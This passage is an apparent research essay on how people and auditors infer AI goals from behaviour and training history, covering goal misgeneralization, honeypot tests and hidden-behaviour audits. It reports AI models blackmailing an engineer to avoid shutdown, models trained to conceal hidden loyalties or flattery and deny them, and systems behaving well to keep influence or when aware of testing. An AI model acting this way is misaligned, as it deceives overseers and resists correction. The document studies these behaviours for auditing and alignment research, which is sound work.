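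*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) likewise found that people generally struggle to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. The researchers then trained agents to act so that their goals would be easier to infer. Among 400 online workers, people identified goals more accurately when the training accounted for how people really behave than when it assumed that they always act optimally.

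In both studies, people had to work out the goal themselves. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, instead told 34 people the objectives and reward structure of two simulated robots before showing them videos of the robots learning. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking vases and then find the exit. The other had to push a box of medication across a table to within a patient's reach. After each video, the researchers asked what goals the robot had.

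Some answers repeated goals from the briefing, such as moving the box to the target. People also went beyond it and thought that the robot wanted to place the medication safely for the patient, although its reward depended only on the distance to the target and on delivery. They could have got this idea from the robot's careful movements or from the story about a patient. In an earlier study, nine people watched an agent cross a frozen lake, and someone inferred that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety wasn't part of that agent's reward either.

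People's answers also changed as the robots improved. In the early videos, some people thought a robot was trying to learn about its surroundings, or that it had no idea of a goal. By the last videos, almost nobody gave the first of these answers. The stated reward was the same throughout, so the robots' behaviour probably explains the change, though participants knew they were watching a robot learn and may have expected its aims to become clearer.

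Some evidence suggests that information about rewards affects the goals people describe. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people who had never studied AI to watch an agent play a strategy game. Two of the four groups saw bars that showed how much reward of each type the agent expected from each option. Afterwards, 46 people wrote that the agent's overall objective was to maximise its long-term score, and 36 of them had seen the bars. But the bars showed what the agent expected at that moment, not how it had been trained. They also presented its choices as a matter of adding up points, so people may just have described what was on the screen.

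### Telling people where the behaviour came from

No published experiment seems to have varied both what people learn about an AI system's training and how the system behaves, and then asked them what its goal is. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* describes two separate lines of research. In one, researchers tell participants that a robot is pre-programmed or that a human controls it. In the other, they change the robot's gaze, speech or general behaviour and see whether people start to treat it as having intentions.

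*How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* reports an experiment that showed people a human face and a robot face. People looked longer at either face when they believed its behaviour was intentional than when they believed it was pre-programmed. A belief about where behaviour comes from can therefore change how people respond to it, but looking time doesn't show what goal, if any, they inferred.

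*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the effect of a training history. In the study, 470 American adults who knew little about AI watched either no video or one of three short videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All three videos explained that the models learn from huge amounts of text. One then presented them as machines that predict the next word, another as tools and the third as companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions.

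Ratings averaged 2.51 among people who had watched a video and 2.44 among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the companion video clearly raised ratings, to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. A second study of 604 people nine months later found the same pattern. So a general account of training made little difference by itself, but how the researchers presented the system did matter.

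This isn't quite a fair test of whether training history matters. People in the no-video group may already have known that language models learn from text. The companion video also gave a different account of what training achieves, claiming that learning from real conversations and human feedback gives the models empathy. And having intentions is different from having a particular goal. A person could rate a chatbot low on intentions and still change their mind about what it is trying to do after learning that its makers had rewarded it for keeping users talking.

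Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, kept an AI's action the same while changing where its goal came from. About 160 people each read one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system decides on its own to seek money to gain influence.

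| Average rating of the AI (0 to 100) | User chooses goal and method | AI chooses the method | AI chooses goal and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the loss | 62.2 | 79.5 | 78.1 |
| Deserves blame | 47.4 | 73.7 | 73.2 |

People's judgments depended on who had chosen the hacking, but hardly at all on whether the AI or the user had chosen the goal of making money. In a later experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped security tests or ignored their results. People then held the user less responsible, but judged the AI much as before. Information about an AI's makers may therefore have little effect on how people see the AI itself. This evidence is only suggestive, because the stories didn't mention training and people were asked about cause and blame, not about which goal the AI had. They could blame a system equally for either of two goals and still be clear about which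 one it has.

Explaining how a system learns can still affect what people do. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), a robot advised people on whether to put on protective gear. They followed its advice more often when it explained both its decision and how it had learned than when it explained only the decision or nothing. They may have trusted the robot more without changing their view of its goal, but the researchers didn't measure that view.

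Existing evidence shows that people attribute goals to AI agents based on what the agents do, and sometimes infer goals that aren't in the stated reward. We don't yet know whether telling people an agent's training history changes the goal they attribute to it.

### An experiment that varies both

The robot with the loading door and the charger could provide the missing test. Participants would read that engineers had rewarded it for reaching the door, or for reaching the charger, or they would read nothing about its training. They would then see one of three films. In the first, the door and the charger are in the same direction, so the robot's route suits both. In the others, it turns towards one and away from the other. With the same invented numbers as before, and a prior of 0.9 for whichever place the engineers rewarded, Baker and colleagues' model gives these probabilities that the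 robot's goal is the door:

| What participants read | Route suits both | Turns towards the door | Turns towards the charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about training | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Engineers rewarded reaching the door | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Engineers rewarded reaching the charger | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The rows differ in the stated training, and the columns differ in the behaviour. If people ignored training, all three rows would match the top one. If they relied only on training, the numbers within each row would be the same.

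The researchers could use real trained agents instead of inventing a training history. Agents with different rewards can behave identically where the door and charger are together, and *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already trains agents and records which of two objects they choose in new settings. Participants could read how such agents were trained and watch films of their behaviour.

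The question would need careful wording, because someone might say the robot's goal is to reach the door and mean only that its makers built it for that. People can think a thing is for one job while expecting it to do another, as with a car that won't start. The researchers should therefore also ask where the robot will go if somebody moves the charger to the other end of the building. They should also let people say it has no goal. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* offers one way to do this. Participants saw 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub and moved a slider to show whether a mechanical or a mental explanation suited its behaviour better.

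### Why AI may differ from animals and tools

Most people know roughly what animals want and what common tools are for, but they seldom know how a particular AI system was trained, so their prior about its goals has to come from elsewhere. One source is their general idea of machines, whose behaviour people believe is pre-programmed, according to *Seeing Minds in Others*. Another source is their own preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic choices, for example about risk, and to predict what generative AI would choose on a person's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose. Individuals' predictions also closely followed their own choices. If an observer's prior is that an AI wants what they would want, an accurate training history might change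 their mind a good deal.

Language models, unlike dogs and hammers, can state goals in words. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* argues that communication is a strong sign of agency even to babies, who will treat a furry box as an agent if it beeps back when somebody talks to it. *The Embodied Hijack* reports that people attribute beliefs and goals to artificial systems even while acknowledging that the systems lack them, and do so most reliably when the systems produce language. The agents in the maze, game and robot-learning experiments didn't talk about their goals, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. When a chatbot says it wants to help, people hear a goal before they have seen whether its actions fit it. The crossed experiment could include stated goals by having the robot announce where it is going, sometimes wrongly.

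Unlike an animal, an AI system has a known maker, who usually says publicly what the system should do. People might therefore treat it like an artifact and give the maker's intention a lot of weight, as Joo and colleagues' participants did when explaining why metal tubes had their shape. But a trained agent, unlike a spade, can learn to pursue a goal its maker never intended, one that earned high reward in training but not elsewhere. An observer who knows only what the maker intended may then be too slow to believe what the agent's behaviour suggests about its goal.

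## What training history and behaviour each reveal about an AI system's goal

The best-known example of an agent learning a goal its makers didn't intend comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the level, and no reward for anything else. The layout changed from level to level, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

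After the agent had learned to reach the coin reliably, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent could still get through the levels, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one that earned its reward. An agent that got stuck or ran into enemies would have lost its abilities, which is a different kind of failure.

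The agent still collected many coins, because anything that runs through a level will bump into some. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that moved and jumped rightwards at random. The small difference may just mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

### Two goals and one record

Someone who watched the agent only in training could not have told whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training level.

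The reward record also can't show whether the agent's goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Suppose an engineer lists the points the agent received in each training level beside the points it would have received for reaching the right-hand end instead. The two lists are identical. The program that awards the points mentions the coin and not the right-hand end, but the agent never saw that program. It received only the points, which rewarded going right exactly as much as getting the coin.

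In Baker and colleagues' terms, the training runs are equally likely under both goals, so no number of them changes an observer's prior. Levels in which the coin has been moved can distinguish the goals. Suppose that an agent seeking the coin would get it in 95% of these new levels, and that an agent going right would get it by accident in 55.5%. Each coin collected then favours the coin-seeking hypothesis by only 0.95 / 0.555 ≈ 1.71 to 1, while each coin missed favours going right by 0.445 / 0.05 = 8.9 to 1. After ten levels with six coins collected and four missed, the evidence favours going right by 8.9⁴ / 1.71⁶, or about 250 to 1.

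This test does not rule out that the agent was heading for walls, because the end of a training level also had one. Langosco and colleagues therefore made an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time.

The training method also used a second component, called a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current position. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. Both components were trained on the same levels and rewards, but the critic came to favour being at the wall, while the other component came to favour moving right. Neither goal follows from the training objective, which was to get the coin.

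### What the history is good for

The researchers would have had no particular reason to test the agent with the coin elsewhere if they had not known from its training history that the coin had always been on the right.

The details of a training history can matter more than the stated reward. When just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, agents became much better at pursuing the coin in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level could later find them anywhere. All these agents, including the one that ran past the coin, were rewarded for getting coins.

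In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent uses keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In new levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. This would surprise someone who knew only what earned the reward, but someone who also knew that keys had been scarce in training might have suspected that the agent would learn to value them, and could have tested it where keys were plentiful.

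Sometimes even the full training record gives no reason to prefer one candidate goal over another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had rewarded reaching something both yellow and line-shaped, much as natural selection favoured frogs that caught things that were both flies and small, dark and moving. Only the new maze showed that the agent followed colour more than shape.

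### The same cheeses for different reasons

Language models can also learn different things from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. A person might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste.

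Before the cheese conversations, the researchers trained each copy on a different set of documents. One set explained the preferences by the value of affordability, and the other by pro-American values. After the conversations, the first model preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations had not covered any of these subjects.

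Someone comparing the models' choices of cheese would probably not have been able to tell their values apart, and reading the cheese conversations wouldn't have helped, since both models had learned from the same ones. But anyone who had read the earlier documents could have made a good guess. This example makes a better case for using training history than the coin example does, although the researchers still had to ask the models about art and politics to check that guess.

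### When good behaviour doesn't carry over

Training can change a system's behaviour in one kind of situation while barely changing it in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models. They used honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down.

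Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test, which reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced the rate to about 3%. Because the AI resisted temptation in both sets of transcripts, an observer who knew only which actions the training had encouraged would have had no reason to expect one model to misbehave five times as often as the other.

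A low score on the honeypots could also mislead. Training on situations like those in the test lowered the score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. When a test closely resembles the training, passing it is weak evidence about a model's goals, just as reaching a coin at the right-hand end was weak evidence that the agent wanted coins.

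Training on conversations in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma improved the honeypot score as much as training on a set of honeypot transcripts about 28 times as large. The conversations had this effect even though they differed more from the honeypots, since the person, not the AI, had to decide what to do. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment.

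Training history helped to explain the original problem. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its training against harmful behaviour consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In the honeypots, the model could act for itself. Kutasov and colleagues think that it fell back on what it had learned from text it was trained on earlier, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. But the researchers reached this explanation only after they had observed the misbehaviour.

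In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says one reason for Anthropic to study what happens inside models is that it needs to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Another is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Less informative written reasoning would also weaken the behavioural evidence about a language model's goal, because written reasoning is often the easiest place to look for it.

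### Searching for hidden behaviour

Langosco and colleagues knew how they had trained their agent, but an outside auditor may not know how a model was made or which situations to test. To study this problem, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models for *AuditBench*. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained it not to admit to it. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it.

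An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An attempt succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator could always chat with the model, and in some attempts it also had another tool:

| Extra tool | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
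| Continuing an answer that the investigator has begun | 51.6% |
| Reports of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used another AI to produce a wide variety of prompts. Without this help, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best tools that did neither.

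None of these tools gave the investigator the training data, so the results can't show how much reading that data would have added. But they do show that the form of training affects how easily an investigator can find the behaviour. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing, the raw-text tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. One likely reason is that a model trained on documents tends to produce similar text when it continues a document. If so, the investigator was partly using the model's behaviour to recover its training history.

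Access to the training history should help most with behaviour that appears only in rare situations. Suppose a model reveals a secret loyalty in response to one prompt in 1,000. An auditor who tries 200 random prompts has only a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% chance of seeing it. An auditor who finds the relevant examples in the training data can go straight to the right prompt. This works only if the data contain recognisable examples, and nothing in the coin agent's training levels was labelled "go right".

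*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another approach. An auditor trains the model further on examples of a suspected behaviour and watches how it learns. This can expose a hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. But the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it, and nobody has yet established how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or raises a false alarm.

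### Judging goals by behaviour alone

So far, history and behaviour have both served as evidence of a goal. One could go further and argue that behaviour under changed conditions settles what a system's goal is, whatever its history.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) attributes a view like this to Daniel Dennett. People say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful because it helps them predict what bears will do as the climate changes, and they don't need to know what goes on in a bear's head to use it. By this standard, the coin agent's goal is to go right, because that description helps us predict what it does when the coin moves.

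Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a measurement. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. Under this definition, a mouse in a maze is directed towards cheese to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is trying to get cheese. A mouse that wanders at random scores lowest, and one that always takes the single best route scores highest.

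Langosco and colleagues used a related method to compare how well two hypotheses explain a system's path through a small grid. Either the system is pursuing some goal, or it has a fixed set of reactions and no goal. One system kept going to where the goal had been in training, and the method gave it a 0.9999 probability of having a goal. Another had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different place, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. The method could therefore distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability without using the system's training history.

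Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to reach a goal square in a grid under varied conditions. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. In grids with a key but no door to unlock, the model still reached the goal square 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. "It wants to reach the goal square" predicts this model's behaviour well but not perfectly, and the tests don't explain what attracted it to the key.

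One objection to the behavioural view is that a system may fail because it lacks the ability, not the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses this by measuring how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. A harder problem, which Arghal and colleagues also raise, is that a system with a harmful goal might behave well because doing so serves that goal. Testing the system under different conditions helps less if it can tell that it is being tested.

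Bellot and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. Their example is an AI that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to do well. It knows exactly how each treatment works in ordinary patients. Now some patients start taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. The AI's choice for them depends on what it believes about how blood pressure and the treatments interact. Two sets of beliefs can agree completely about ordinary patients and still disagree here. In their example, the proportions of patients who would do well are:

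| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, on either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second set of beliefs | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first set of beliefs would choose B for the patients on the second drug, and one with the second set would choose A. No amount of watching the AI treat ordinary patients would reveal which it will choose. The observer in this example already knows the AI's goal, and someone who had to infer both the goal and the beliefs would be in a worse position.

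A defender of the behavioural view can suggest watching the AI treat some patients who take the second drug. That would settle this case, but there will always be other situations that nobody has tested. Arghal and colleagues note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if, among other things, the agent always acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

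Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is an objective fact to measure. A mouse that chases cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting it, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering aimlessly. They conclude that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who shares Dennett's outlook could accept much of this. Swapping the cheese for bread would show whether the mouse wants cheese in particular, and if no possible test could separate two descriptions of its goal, the mouse would behave the same way whichever was true.

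### Judging goals by history

The historical theory of function suggests another criterion, that a system's goal is whatever its training selected it for. In Sober's terms, training involved selection *of* agents that went right but selection *for* getting coins, because the reward depended on reaching the coin and would have done so wherever the coin was placed. On this criterion, the agent's goal is to get the coin, and it makes a mistake when it runs past one.

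This doesn't count as a mistake on a purely behavioural criterion, because an agent whose goal is to go right succeeds whenever it reaches the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires facts about both training history and behaviour, because it compares the objective that the designers trained for with the one the agent appears to pursue.

The historical criterion wrongly predicts that the agent will turn back for a coin. It works better for identifying what the agent is *for*. A diseased heart is for pumping even though it can't pump, and the agent is for getting coins even though it ignores them. People who want to know whether an AI system is safe to use need to know what it will do, so the behavioural criterion is more useful for that purpose.

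A more modest position uses training history to predict a system's goals, not to define them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* starts from the principle that training strengthens the patterns inside a system that produce rewarded behaviour. Knowing what a training process rewards therefore helps predict which motivations would do best in it. If the rewards are flawed, for example because a program can pass a faulty test without working properly, the motivation the developers intended will not be among those that do best.

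Knowing that a system scored highly in training narrows down its possible motivations but still leaves very different ones. The system might want reward. It might have a long-term aim and score highly to keep its influence until it can pursue that aim. Or it might have narrower habits that happened to score well in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that all of these can produce the same behaviour in training and very different behaviour once people start using the system.

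Developers could try to separate some of these motivations by credibly offering a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that seeks reward should accept. A system that seeks to keep its influence should refuse, because accepting would lead the developers to correct it, but so should a system with good motives. The test can therefore detect a reward-seeker, but it can't show whether a system that refuses is safe.

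Predictions based on training history also go out of date. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* says that the model leaves out the effects of reflection, which may turn out to be the main source of an AI's motivations. Systems that have memory and communicate with one another may also change during use, and the record of their original training would then cover only part of their history.

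Even a complete training history helps predict an AI system's behaviour only through the effects it left in the system. If two systems had exactly the same network and the same memory, they would be equally likely to take any given action in the same situation, even if one had learned to act that way and the other had got its settings by chance. An observer who already understood the network completely would gain nothing by learning its history. Nobody understands a large language model that well, though Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map of the grid and parts of the model's plans from its internal activity.
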